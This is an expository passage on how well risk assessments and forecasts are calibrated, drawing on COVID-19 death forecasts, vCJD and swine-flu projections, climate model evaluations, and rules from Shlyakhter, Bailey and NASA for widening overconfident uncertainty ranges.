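In April 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a University of Massachusetts laboratory set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many teams in a common format. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) assessed forecasts of weekly deaths from 28 models, made between April 2020 and October 2021. One model was an ensemble that combined the teams' forecasts each week. Another was a baseline that predicted the same number of deaths as the week before, with a range based on past week-to-week changes.

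The table covers forecasts for the 50 states one to four weeks ahead. The last column shows a version of the score described earlier, which rewards narrow ranges and penalizes misses. Lower scores are better, and the baseline scores 1.

| Model | Coverage of 50% ranges | Coverage of 95% ranges | Score relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 53% | 90% | 0.61 |
| UMass-MechBayes | 56% | 93% | 0.63 |
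| Baseline | 51% | 88% | 1.00 |
| IHME's later model | 25% | 59% | 0.79 |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 9% | 31% | 1.37 |
| Median of all 28 | 41% | 79% | 0.89 |

The median model's 95% ranges missed 21 percent of outcomes, about four times the expected 5 percent. IHME's first forecasts did far worse, but they were tested on daily counts, which are more erratic than weekly totals. The baseline used no information about how the disease spreads, yet its 95% ranges were better calibrated than those of 24 of the other 27 models because it based their width on past changes. IHME's later model scored better overall than the baseline even though its ranges missed too many outcomes, so a forecaster can predict well and still be badly overconfident.

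For most models, coverage changed little between one-week and four-week forecasts, because the ranges widened as the errors grew. A few teams forecast as far as 20 weeks ahead. Coverage of their 95% ranges stayed the same or fell at longer horizons, and the worst problem with these forecasts was that they underestimated how much deaths might rise.

The ensemble was the most accurate model overall, but it did worse when the trend changed. Models generally predicted too few deaths while a wave was rising and too many while it was falling. Because they often erred in the same direction, combining them did not remove the error. During waves in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% ranges contained fewer than 80% of outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan they contained at least 95%, but only because they were very wide.

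Cramer and colleagues warned against judging models only in weeks when dramatic changes occurred. A model that constantly predicted such changes would look good on that test. Testing hazard maps only where large earthquakes have struck creates a similar problem.

Case forecasts were less reliable than death forecasts, as deaths follow cases by several weeks and are easier to predict. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* found that fewer than half of the 95% ranges contained the actual number of cases as cases grew in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two-thirds of the case models did worse than assuming that the number of cases would stay the same.

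### Why forecasters missed

Infections multiply, so a small error in the growth rate soon produces a large error in the projection. Over 30 days, infections grow 1,024-fold if they double every three days, but 181-fold if they double every four. New York officials, who believed that infections were doubling almost every three days, feared that the state might need up to 140,000 hospital beds. On April 10, New York had 18,569 COVID-19 patients in hospital. Over 30 days, a doubling time of 4.2 days instead of 3 would account for the whole difference.

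Forecasters also had to predict how people would behave. The Hub asked teams to allow for every possible change in policy and behavior, but only 7 of the 28 models explicitly assumed that behavior would change. A team that projects the current trend forward will miss the point at which people start or stop avoiding one another. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* concluded that social and political responses limit useful forecasts to short periods.

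The virus changed too. The Alpha and Delta variants spread faster than earlier ones, so a model that relied on earlier data would project too few deaths. The data were also incomplete. *Long-term forecasts of the COVID-19 epidemic* lists unreported cases, late reports and too few tests among the sources of uncertainty. If doctors miss many deaths early on and then test more widely, recorded deaths will rise faster than actual deaths, and a curve fitted to the records will be too steep.

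### Did the forecasts prevent their own predictions from coming true?

In June 2020, Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner argued in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* that forecasters had exaggerated the danger and that governments had imposed harmful restrictions as a result. Besides the New York hospital beds, they cited a model that had predicted more than 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening. The actual number was 896. They also pointed to earlier epidemics in which the feared number of deaths was far too high.

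In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) replied that nobody can judge a forecast by its later accuracy if it leads people to act. They also argued that rare, enormous outbreaks account for so many epidemic deaths that a single-number forecast is useless, and that governments should prepare for the extremes. *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* similarly notes that a dire prediction can change behavior enough to reduce infections.

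Ioannidis and colleagues did not accept that restrictions explained the gap. They wrote in an earlier version of their paper that evidence from American cities in the 1918 influenza pandemic suggested such measures had reduced deaths by only 10 to 20 percent, whereas the Imperial model implied they could cut deaths from 510,000 to 20,000. This is a reasonable objection to the model's assumptions, but, as they acknowledged, the 1918 evidence is old and concerns a different virus.

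The feedback argument can explain why some forecasts were too high, but not IHME's next-day misses, because people who die on a given day usually caught the virus weeks earlier. It also doesn't explain why British experts and many of the Hub's models predicted too few deaths. A forecaster who exaggerated could also use the argument as a defense, by crediting a low death toll to the warning. Forecasters can reduce this problem by stating which policies they assume and publishing their models, so that others can rerun them with the policies governments actually chose.

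One of the critics, Ioannidis, had estimated on April 9 that COVID-19 would kill fewer than 40,000 Americans that season, but the total passed 100,000 in late May. He and his coauthors later acknowledged the error, and Gelman (2020), in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, criticized them for omitting it from the first version of their paper. Gelman considered IHME's faults unrepresentative of more serious models and defended the Imperial team, while disclosing that he had worked with one of its members. He also described a columnist who had criticized the upper ends of the Imperial epidemiologist Neil Ferguson's ranges for earlier epidemics as failed predictions, although the upper end of a sound range should usually be higher than the outcome.

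## Do well-known failures give a fair sample of risk assessments?

The reactor study, the shuttle estimates and Japan's hazard map are famous largely because critics or disasters showed they were wrong. Assessments that turn out well attract much less attention, so a list of famous failures can't show how often assessments fail.

Suppose assessors state a thousand 90% ranges, all perfectly calibrated. About 100 outcomes will fall outside their ranges. If the misses split evenly between the two ends, about 50 will be worse than the range allowed, with more deaths or stronger shaking. A book about only those 50 disasters could make the experts look overconfident, even though none of them was.

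If the ranges are instead too narrow and only 60 percent of them contain the outcome, about 400 will miss, 200 of them on the dangerous side. An author looking for ten examples can easily find them in either case, so the examples are no evidence about which case is true.

The size of the misses is more informative. Suppose errors follow a bell curve and the 90% ranges are calibrated. Then only about one outcome in 2,000 will be at least twice as far above the middle of its range as the top of the range is. Ten misses that large among 1,000 ranges would be strong evidence of overconfidence, but ten among 20,000 would be about what we'd expect by chance. For famous failures, nobody usually knows how many assessments the examples came from. Large misses are also more common when errors have a longer tail than a bell curve.

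### Other forms of selection

A critic can also choose when to stop the comparison. As the sea-ice record showed, the same kind of projection can look too cautious in one year and too alarming a decade later. Researchers can avoid this problem by setting the end date in advance, or for a reason unrelated to the result.

Writers describing a well-known failure can often choose among several published risk estimates. Before the Challenger accident, estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle ranged from 1 in 35, in an Air Force study, to 1 in 100,000, from NASA managers. Citing the managers' figure makes the case look like a severe failure of risk assessment, while citing the Air Force study makes it look like a warning that NASA ignored. Both descriptions are accurate, but a count of failures would have to include both estimates.

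Finally, a critic can judge an old document by a newer standard. Widening the reactor study's range pushes its mean core-melt probability above 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, but that limit comes from the NRC's current guide, so Rasmussen's team had not claimed that reactors met it.

### Failures that nobody notices

Selection can also hide failures, especially when the assessed event is rare. Suppose that a thousand facilities each have a range for the yearly probability of an accident, and that the upper end of every range is 1 in 100,000, but the true probability at each facility is 1 in 10,000. Over 30 years, each facility has a 0.3 percent chance of an accident, so about three of the thousand will have one. All thousand ranges were too low by at least a factor of 10, but about 997 of the facilities would have had no accident to reveal the error.

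People would find 100 misses in the first example, where every range was sound, but three accidents in this one, where every range was wrong. The number of known failures is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the assessments, and can make them look worse or better than they are. The first problem matters more for quantities that people eventually measure, such as deaths in an epidemic, and the second for the probabilities of rare accidents.

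Assessments can also disappear because the people who commissioned them dislike the answer. During the Apollo program, NASA hired General Electric to estimate the chance of landing a man on the moon and returning him safely. IEEE Spectrum reports that the estimate was "less than 5 percent" and that NASA's administrator stopped the work because he feared irreparable harm if the numbers became public. An agency that shelves its pessimistic estimates and keeps the optimistic ones will leave a record that is too optimistic, even if its analysts are unbiased.

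### Estimates that were too pessimistic

Apollo astronauts landed on the moon in six of seven attempts, and every crew that set out for it came home. If General Electric's figure was the chance of success for a single mission, the probability of at least six successes in seven attempts was no more than about 1 in 10 million. If it was the chance that the program would ever succeed, NASA achieved something with a probability below 1 in 20.

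The evidence for the figure is weak. Haggai Cohen, NASA's deputy chief engineer during Apollo, recalled it about two decades later. The figure was given without a range, so there is no range to check against the outcome. Although engineers may have improved the spacecraft after General Electric's analysis, the figure probably overstated the risk, but nobody can say by how much without knowing what it meant.

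Too much pessimism can also be dangerous. In *NASA's Understanding of Risk in Apollo and Shuttle*, Jones (2018) argues that NASA's decision to abandon risk analysis after these results was the ultimate cause of both shuttle accidents, because engineers then designed the shuttle without such analysis and made it unnecessarily risky. Attributing both accidents to one cause is a strong claim, but the sequence of events is consistent with it.

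The British government's worst case for the 2009 swine flu pandemic would have been an even larger error if it had been a prediction. In July 2009, officials released planning figures that included 65,000 deaths. By March 18, 2010, the known death toll was 457, lower by a factor of 142. *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), an official review of the response, explains that the 65,000 was a "reasonable worst case" for organizations to prepare for. England's chief medical officer took care to tell journalists that it was not a prediction, but many people got the impression that it was.

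Several of the people Hine interviewed objected to the way officials had calculated the worst case. If analysts choose the most pessimistic value for every input, the combined result is extremely unlikely. For example, deaths depend on the share of people who fall ill and the share of those who die. Suppose the two shares are independent and equally uncertain, with lognormal distributions. If the analyst sets both at their 95th percentile, the resulting number of deaths is at its 99th percentile. With four such inputs, all set at their 95th percentile, the chance of a worse outcome is about 1 in 2,000. A reader who assumed that a "reasonable" worst case had a 1-in-20 chance of being exceeded would overestimate the danger.

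The government did not attach a probability to the 65,000 figure, so nobody can score it as the top of a range. One mild pandemic doesn't show that the figure was unreasonable to plan for. A UK government science summary counts four influenza pandemics in the past 100 years, one of which, in 1918, killed an estimated 200,000 people in England and Wales. The planning framework in force before swine flu had a higher worst case of 750,000 additional deaths, according to Hine. But 65,000 was far too high as an indication of what would probably happen in 2009.

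Part of the difficulty was that many infected people had no symptoms, so modelers didn't know how many people had caught the virus and couldn't work out what share of them it killed. Hine found that once modelers had data from the first wave, their forecasts of the second were very accurate. But officials never used those forecasts publicly, because they were still concentrating on worst cases. The public therefore remembers the worst case and has never heard of the accurate forecasts.

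### British forecasts of variant CJD

Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD) is a fatal brain disease that people caught by eating beef from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues (2002), in *The transmission dynamics of BSE and vCJD*, estimated that about 750,000 infected animals had entered the food supply in Great Britain. They projected deaths from that exposure and the incubation period, the time between infection and symptoms, but they didn't know how long that period was or how easily the disease passed from cattle to people. The first few deaths could have been most of a small epidemic with a short incubation period or the start of an enormous epidemic with a long one.

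Using deaths through 1997, the group had found that there could be anywhere from a very small number of cases to more than a million by 2040. Two more years of data lowered the upper limit to about 140,000. *Updated projections of future vCJD deaths in the UK* (Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues, 2003) reported that the upper limit for future cases had fallen from about 50,000 to 7,000 to 540 as deaths from 2001 and 2002 were added.

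The table compares the 2003 projections with the official count in NCJDRSU's *Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease in the UK (By Calendar Year)* (2025). The third column adds the results of a survey that had found signs of infection in 1 of 8,318 stored appendixes, suggesting that more people might be infected than the deaths implied.

| Period | Best estimate and 95% range, from deaths alone | Best estimate and 95% range, with appendix survey | Actual deaths |
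|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2005 | 20 (3–70) | 28 (4–72) | 32 |
| 2003–2008 | 40 (8–138) | 60 (9–152) | 44 |
| 2003–2080 | 40 (9–540) | 100 (10–2,600) | 57 by February 2025 |

Both ranges for each of the first two periods contained the outcome, and the long-term ranges have held so far, with the last death in 2016. But the periods overlap and all six ranges concern the same epidemic, so this is little more than one success. The projections covered only infections from food in people with one genetic type, about 40 percent of the population, while the official count has no such limits. That difference is unlikely to change the result because the counts are far inside the ranges.

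The earlier projections are harder to judge. They ranged from very few deaths to more than a million, and the total, 178, fell within that range. But the researchers had described possible scenarios without giving the range a probability. The range was certainly too wide to be much help in planning hospital care. Still, an outcome near the bottom doesn't prove that the researchers should have ruled out a large epidemic. They had too little data to do so, and they narrowed the range quickly as more arrived.

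How accurate these estimates look also depends on which one someone picks. A critic could accuse epidemiologists of alarmism by comparing the million with the 178 deaths. A defender could cite the 2003 estimate of 40 deaths from 2003 through 2008, when the actual number was 44. Neil Ferguson, whose upper limits a columnist later criticized as failed predictions, belonged to the group that produced all of these estimates.

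Researchers can select their successes too. In the 2002 paper, a review of their own work, Ghani and colleagues note that they correctly predicted that BSE cases in Portugal would peak in 1999. Such examples don't show how many of a group's predictions failed.

The appendix survey also had a selection problem, because the researchers interrupted it to report the positive sample. Stopping a survey when an infection is found tends to overstate how common infections are. Ghani and colleagues used a formula that allows for this kind of stopping, which they could do because they knew why the survey was interrupted. A list of famous failures can't be corrected in this way unless someone knows how the list was made.

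### Past projections of global temperature

Hand-picking is less of a problem when researchers state a rule for choosing cases and include every case that meets it. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, searched for papers published before the early 1990s that projected both future temperatures and future carbon dioxide levels. They found 14 projections in 11 papers, and added the main projections from the IPCC's first three reports. They compared all 17 with the warming that followed publication, up to the end of the projection or 2017, when their data on greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate ended.

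Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with the observed warming, meaning the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference included zero. Four projected too much warming and three too little. On average, the projections scored 0.69 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than assuming no change.

Seven failures are still more than the one or so expected if the projections had been right apart from random variation. Many of the errors came from assumptions about future amounts of greenhouse gases and other pollutants, which depend on human behavior. When Hausfather and colleagues measured warming against the strength of these influences instead of against time, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, which supports the models' physics. But someone in 1988 planning for future temperatures also had to be right about emissions.

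A 1988 projection by James Hansen and colleagues shows why a sampling rule is useful. They published three scenarios and called the middle one, Scenario B, "perhaps the most plausible." It projected about 54 percent more warming than occurred, and critics have used it as evidence that climate models exaggerate. Scenario B is a fair test of Hansen's team, since they considered it the most plausible, but one team's projection is not a fair test of all climate models. The 17 projections together show no clear tendency to be too high or too low.

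The comparison is a limited test of risk assessments. It examined the central trends rather than the stated ranges, so it provides evidence about bias but little about overconfidence. The projections are not independent, since three came from the 1988 paper and the comparison judged them all against the same temperature record. Short projections also pass more easily, because the observed trend over a short period is uncertain. A later IPCC chart, *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*, extends the temperature record to 2020 but shows only a selection of prominent projections.

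### Samples that nobody picked for their failures

The best protection against selection is to collect the ranges before anyone knows the outcomes and then score them all. The US Forecast Hub did this for COVID-19 deaths, as did the researchers who surveyed British experts in April 2020 and those who ran the experiments with weather forecasters. Henrion and Fischhoff compared particle measurements after the newer values were known, so their study is less protected against selection, but they used hundreds of estimates rather than a few notorious ones.

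| Ranges | When researchers chose the sample | Expected misses | Actual misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle properties, 306 estimates | after the outcomes | 2% | 7% |
| Weather forecasters' 75% ranges, two experiments | before | 25% | 27% and 21% |
| British experts' 75% ranges, four COVID-19 questions | before | 25% | 43–64% |
| Forecast Hub, median model's 95% ranges | before | 5% | 21% |
| Forecast Hub, ensemble's 95% ranges | before | 5% | 10% |

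Laboratory quizzes fall between these samples and the famous cases in how fairly they sample people's judgments. The experimenters score every answer, so they can't leave out the participants who did well. But they know the correct answers when they write the questions, and may choose questions with surprising answers because those are more interesting. That could unintentionally raise the surprise rate.

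The reactor study, the shuttle estimates and the Tohoku hazard map are hand-picked, as are the IPCC's 2007 sea-level range and the first IHME forecasts, which are well known because people argued about them. Because these cases aren't a fair sample, they can't show how common an error is, but they can show that it happened and explain it. For example, the Lewis panel found that Rasmussen's team had left sources of uncertainty out of its calculation, and that finding holds regardless of how many other studies did the same.

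### How much overconfidence remains?

Overconfidence is still common outside the famous cases, in samples that were not selected for failure. In the table, every group except the weather forecasters missed roughly two to four times as often as it should have. These samples have other weaknesses. The forecasters volunteered, many of the misses came from the same pandemic, and the forecasts cover measurable quantities, mostly over short periods.

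Well-known failures make the problem look larger than it is. Suppose someone picks the ten worst misses on the dangerous side from a thousand perfectly calibrated 90% ranges with bell-curve errors. Each of those ten ranges would have to be at least about 1.4 times as wide to contain its outcome, although the full set of a thousand needs no widening. Real disasters come from a much larger and unknown number of assessments, so the distortion could be greater. The thousandfold gap between the estimates of NASA's managers and engineers therefore doesn't show how wrong a typical assessment is.

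Looking only at well-known failures most distorts our picture of whether assessments tend to put risk too low or too high. Investigators write reports after a reactor melts down, but rarely after one runs safely for 40 years with a risk estimate that was ten times too high. A collection of disasters will therefore contain almost only underestimates, even if overestimates are just as common among all assessments. In fairer samples, the errors don't consistently go in one direction. British experts predicted too few COVID-19 deaths, while the Hub's models predicted too few when a wave was rising and too many when it was falling. Hazard maps have tended to predict more shaking than people recorded.

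This does not mean that estimates of rare catastrophes are as likely to be too high as too low. The scarcity of known failures isn't reassuring, because the thousand facilities in the earlier example would produce few accidents even if every estimate were ten times too low. To move a range upward, an analyst needs a reason from the assessment itself, such as the IPCC's omission of faster ice flow in 2007. There was no clear reason to do so for the reactor study, because some of its faults had raised the estimate and others had lowered it.

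## Can past misses be turned into a rule for widening ranges?

An analyst who knows that earlier ranges were too narrow can widen the next one, but has to decide by how much. Physicists, reactor analysts and NASA researchers have each derived a widening rule or a safety margin from past errors. These rules work reasonably well for new estimates that resemble the old ones, but badly when the original range has almost no width or assigns no probability to the worst outcomes, because multiplying such a range changes very little.

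### Shlyakhter's rule

Alexander Shlyakhter, a physicist at Harvard, built his rule from comparisons like the one Henrion and Fischhoff had made for physical constants. Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, divided each past error by the standard error that the original researchers had stated:

x = (later value − old value) / old standard error

In 1961, for example, the recommended value for the electron's mass was 0.510976 MeV, give or take 0.000007. By 1990 the recommended value was 0.510999 MeV, so the 1961 value was off by 3.3 times its stated standard error.

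Shlyakhter collected 340 such pairs from particle and nuclear physics. Depending on the dataset, 15 to 30 percent of the errors were larger than two standard errors, where a bell curve predicts 5 percent. About 5 percent were larger than four standard errors, roughly 700 times as many as a bell curve predicts.

To explain this pattern, he supposed that each error does follow a bell curve, but that the researchers misjudged its width. Let t be the true standard error divided by the stated one. Since most researchers are overconfident, he assumed that t is never below 1 and that its values above 1 follow half of a bell curve with spread u:

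f(t) = √(2/π) × (1/u) × exp(−(t − 1)² / 2u²), for t > 1

If u is zero, every stated error is correct. As u grows, researchers understate their errors by more on average, and some understate them badly.

A very large miss can come from a slight understatement and extremely bad luck, or from a large understatement and ordinary luck. For a given t, the chance of a miss of size x falls off as exp(−x²/2t²), while large values of t become rarer roughly as exp(−t²/2u²). The product of the two is greatest when t² = ux, and substituting that value gives

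exp(−x/2u) × exp(−x/2u) = exp(−x/u)

The chance of a large miss therefore falls exponentially with x, which is much slower than the fall of a bell curve. For u of at least 1 and x of at least 3, Shlyakhter gives a quick approximation:

chance of an error beyond x standard errors ≈ exp(−x / (0.7u + 0.6))

A u of about 1 best fitted the physical measurements, and it also fitted repeat measurements of uranium in soil around a former weapons plant in Ohio. A u of about 3 fitted United Nations projections of individual countries' populations in 1985 and US projections of energy use in 1990. Both sets of projections gave low and high figures but no stated probability, so Shlyakhter assumed that each range had a 68 percent chance of containing the outcome.

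The widening factors below come from Shlyakhter and Kammen, in *Uncertainties in Modeling Low Probability/High Consequence Events*.

| | u | Average true error ÷ stated error | Chance of a miss beyond three standard errors | Widening factor for a 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 0 | 1 | 0.27% | 1 |
| Physical measurements | about 1 | 1.8 | 10% | 1.9 |
| Population and energy forecasts | about 3 | 3.4 | 33% | 4.1 |

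Shlyakhter and Kammen applied the rule to a UN projection of France's 2005 population. The UN's range was 58.0 to 59.7 million, with a central figure of 58.9 million. They treated this as a 95% range and multiplied the distance from the central figure to each end by 4.1, which gave 55.2 to 62.1 million. France had about 61 million people in 2005, not counting its overseas territories, which is above the original range but inside the widened one.

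### Bailey's heavier tails

The exponential curve fits moderate misses better than extreme ones. Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, reports that a statistical test on the physical measurements rejected the curve unless he left out errors of more than four standard errors.

Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, ran a much larger test on 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, from drug trial results to particle masses. He compared every pair of measurements of the same quantity, so he didn't need to know the true values. For each pair, he divided the difference by the combined uncertainty, √(u₁² + u₂²), where u₁ and u₂ are the two stated standard errors. The table shows how often pairs disagreed by more than 3, 5 and 10 times that uncertainty, alongside the probabilities from Shlyakhter's formula.

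| | Beyond 3 | Beyond 5 | Beyond 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 0.27% | 0.00006% | practically zero |
| Shlyakhter's formula, u = 1 | 10% | 2.1% | 0.05% |
| Medical research | 7.4% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Particle physics | 7.5% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 8.2% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Fundamental constants | 14% | 7.8% | 2.9% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 23% | 12% | 4.2% |

The formula works well in medicine and particle physics for disagreements of up to 5, but at 10 it underestimates the chance of one in every field, by a factor of 6 to 90. Bailey found that the tails follow a power law. In nuclear physics, disagreements of 10 are about a quarter as common as disagreements of 5, whereas under the exponential formula they would be about a fiftieth as common. He points out that the earlier studies with exponential tails had all excluded some measurements. Shlyakhter, for instance,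 had dropped every physical measurement that was off by ten standard errors or more.

Some of the extreme disagreements were plain mistakes. One laboratory reported the radioactivity of a water sample as 139,352 units, give or take 0.82, when the true figure was about 31. Other errors were subtler. In 1996 Germany's national measurement institute published a value for the strength of gravity that was 50 standard errors from the accepted one, and its researchers took eight years to find the faulty assumption behind it. Newer measurements generally had tails as heavy as those of older ones. Six leading national laboratories did much better than average on physical standards such as length and mass, but no better than others when they measured chemicals in samples such as fish or sediment.

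Bailey also found that scientists judge the size of their ordinary errors fairly well, which makes it hard to correct ranges with a single factor. In particle physics, a 95% range would have to be 1.9 times as wide to reach its stated coverage, the same factor that Shlyakhter and Kammen give for physical measurements. A 99.6% range would have to be about 3.5 times as wide. A factor that corrects 95% ranges will therefore still leave too little probability for rare, extreme outcomes, which matter most in a catastrophic risk assessment.

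### Reading the 5th percentile as the 20th

Reactor analysts used a simpler rule. The Reactor Safety Study had given lognormal distributions for the failure rates of pumps, valves and other components. *On Broadening Failure Rate Distributions in PRA Uncertainty Analyses* (Martz, 1984) reports that several later risk assessments broadened these distributions to compensate for biases in the experts' estimates. The popular method turned each 90% range into a 60% range by keeping its endpoints but treating them as the 20th and 80th percentiles instead of the 5th and 95th.

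In a bell curve, the 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations from the middle and the 80th is 0.842. Moving the label from one to the other multiplies the standard deviation of the logarithm by

1.645 / 0.842 = 1.95

The range becomes 1.95 times as wide on a logarithmic scale, which means raising the error factor to the power of 1.95. The table also shows a milder correction, which treats the ends of the range as the 12th and 88th percentiles.

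| Original error factor | Read as 12th and 88th | Read as 20th and 80th | Original mean ÷ median | Mean ÷ median, 20th and 80th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.7 | 8.6 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 23 | 1.6 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 25 | 90 | 2.7 | 42 |

Martz made the milder correction, using a statistical model of the variation among experts to estimate how much widening the evidence supported. In one case, the most he could justify was the 12th percentile. In another, the popular method gave a curve more than 100 times broader than his.

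The popular method assumes that experts' 90% ranges miss 40% of the time. Alpert and Raiffa's students missed about that often, but Henrion and Fischhoff's particle physicists missed far less often. The right percentile depends on which group reactor experts more closely resemble. Apostolakis (1985) discusses the quality of expert estimates in *The Broadening of Failure Rate Distributions in Risk Analysis: How Good Are the Experts?*

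Analysts applied this rule to components, but applying it to the study's core-melt estimate would raise the error factor from 5 to 23, close to the 20 that Erdmann and Kelly got by a different method. With the median still at 1 in 20,000, the mean would rise from 1 in 12,000 to about 1 in 3,200. That is nearly the same as the average of the plant risk assessments published by early 1983, about 3 in 10,000. This match only weakly supports the rule, because it is a single comparison and some of those assessments may themselves have used broadened failure rates.

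### NASA's allowance for unknown risks

Benjamin and colleagues proposed a margin for risks that analysts don't know about or don't take seriously enough. They compared the total risk early in a program with the part that a detailed analysis could have found at the time. For the shuttle, the total was about five times that part before Challenger's last flight, and still about three times that part before the 87th flight.

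For rockets with long launch records, the ratio of total to known risk was estimated from how failure rates fell over time. The ratio was about 3 for the American Atlas and about 10 for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz, which engineers had developed in a great hurry. It was about 1 for the American Delta. Delta was based on an earlier rocket, Thor, which had failed in 5 of its first 10 launches, and engineers had already replaced the parts that proved unreliable. In all these programs, the total risk halved after about 40 flights because engineers fixed each fault once it appeared.

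Benjamin and colleagues turned these ratios into guidelines. The margin is the unknown risk divided by the known risk, so

total risk = known risk × (1 + margin)

| Margin | Conditions | Main example | Known risk must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 flights or equivalent, and risk has leveled off | All four programs after 125 flights | the threshold |
| 1 | Little time pressure, safety comes first, familiar technology | Delta | 1/2 of the threshold |
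| 2 | Moderate time pressure, cost and schedule matter as much as safety | Atlas | 1/3 |
| 4 | Significant time pressure, new technology, hierarchical management | Shuttle | 1/5 |
| up to 9 | Extreme time pressure, cost and schedule matter more than safety | Molniya and Soyuz | 1/10 |

Suppose the threshold for losing a crew is 1 in 500 per flight and the analysis of a new spacecraft gives a risk of 1 in 1,000. The spacecraft seems to pass. But a margin of 4 adds four times the calculated risk, which brings the total to 1 in 200, so the spacecraft fails. To pass, it would need a calculated risk below 1 in 2,500.

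This allowance raises the estimate without widening the range around it, so it corrects for bias but not for any overconfidence. Raising the estimate is reasonable because an accident that analysts left out can only add to the total. But the estimate for known accidents may already be too high, as parts of the reactor study's estimate were, and the allowance would then make the error worse.

The guidelines are also based on little data. Each of the four higher margins relies mainly on one launch program, and the researchers knew how each program had turned out when they described its management and time pressure. As further support, they cite reactors, where they put total risk at 4 to 10 times the reactor study's prediction. The factor of 4 compares one accident per 5,000 reactor-years worldwide with the study's median of 1 in 20,000. Using the study's mean, 1 in 12,000, would have given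 a factor of 2.4.

The shuttle flights after Challenger allow a rough test of the guidelines' margin of 4, which is based on the shuttle's first 75 flights. The 1988 assessment put the risk before payload release at 1 in 78 per flight, and the margin would have raised this to about 1 in 16. Flights 26 to 75 had no losses. The chance of that was about 4 percent if the risk was 1 in 16, and 52 percent if it was 1 in 78. NASA may have been lucky, but the result suggests that the margin was too large for a vehicle that had already flown 25 times and been partly redesigned. The guidelines are meant for new systems, so this is not a fair test of the margin before a first flight.

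### Adding a term for a flawed argument

Multiplying a risk of zero still gives zero. Japan's hazard model gave no probability to a magnitude 9 earthquake off Tohoku, so no margin of this kind would have helped. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) offer a way around this in *Probing the Improbable*, a paper on estimating very unlikely disasters that takes particle colliders as its main example. They point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability of an accident is

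P(accident) = P(accident if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(accident if the argument is flawed) × P(flawed)

The second part is the model-failure term, which has the same form as the earlier calculation for Tohoku. There, allowing a 10 percent chance that the assumed limit on earthquake size was wrong raised the 30-year probability of a magnitude 9 earthquake from effectively zero to 0.6 percent.

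Allowing for a flawed argument matters most when the calculated risk is much smaller than the chance of a flaw. NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000. Suppose their argument had a 1 percent chance of being flawed, and that the risk if it was flawed was 1 in 50, the rate Feynman suggested for a mature rocket. The total risk would then have been about 1 in 4,800, more than 20 times the managers' figure. With a 10 percent chance of a flaw, it would have been about 1 in 500. Even if the managers had recalculated their figure as 1 in a million, the total would hardly have changed.

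The formula follows from the rules of probability, so the hard part is choosing the numbers. Bailey's data give some idea of how often scientific work contains a serious error. Between 2 and 12 percent of pairs of measurements disagreed by more than five times their combined uncertainty. If one measurement in each of those pairs was badly wrong, then roughly 1 to 6 percent of all measurements were badly wrong. That suggests a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious error would be too low for most risk analyses, which are usually checked less than repeated measurements are.

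The probability of an accident if the argument is flawed is harder to estimate. An analyst can sometimes use a cruder estimate that doesn't depend on the argument, such as the failure rate of older rockets. Without one, the analyst has to guess, and the guess may largely determine the total risk estimate. A flaw can also mean the true risk is lower than calculated, but if the calculated risk is already tiny, correcting for this can't reduce the total by much.

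### Which past errors count?

All these corrections depend on which past cases are chosen. To reach 95% coverage, 95% ranges in medical research would have to be 1.8 times as wide, and those in Bailey's comparisons between laboratories would have to be 4.6 times as wide. The median person in Yaniv and Foster's experiment needed ranges 17 times as wide, while Murphy and Winkler's weather forecasters needed almost no correction. Someone assessing a new kind of risk has to decide which of these groups is the best guide, and that choice can change the width of the range tenfold.

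Analysts can also make the factor too small by leaving out the worst misses. Shlyakhter and Kammen excluded 31 of the 164 countries in the UN population data because of extreme errors, some as large as 300 standard errors. The causes included refugees fleeing wars, unreliable censuses and governments that misreported their populations. Faulty censuses are arguably not the forecaster's mistake, but a wider range should allow for surprises like wars. If the rule works as intended for the other 133 countries, its 95% ranges contain the outcome for about 126 of them, which is 77 percent of the original 164.

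Shlyakhter dropped even more of the energy forecasts, 144 of 544, because their errors were more than 100 times the stated uncertainty, so the widened ranges would contain only about 70 percent of the full set. Errors can be that large relative to the range when the low and high figures are almost the same. Widening such a range by a factor of 4 can't correct it. The analyst would have to discard it and take a width directly from past errors.

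The US Forecast Hub's baseline model used past errors to set the width of its ranges for COVID-19 deaths, and it had better coverage than most of the other models. But it had a long series of recent, similar errors to work from, which analysts of rare accidents don't have.

### Do the factors hold for new estimates?

A factor taken from old errors is useful only if errors stay the same size relative to the stated uncertainties, which they often do within a field. Measurements of the average lifetime of a neutron became more accurate over the decades, but Shlyakhter found that their errors did not shrink relative to the stated uncertainties. Energy forecasts made in 1987 for 1990 had slightly smaller errors than those made in 1983, but their ranges were also narrower, so the actual values fell outside them about as often.

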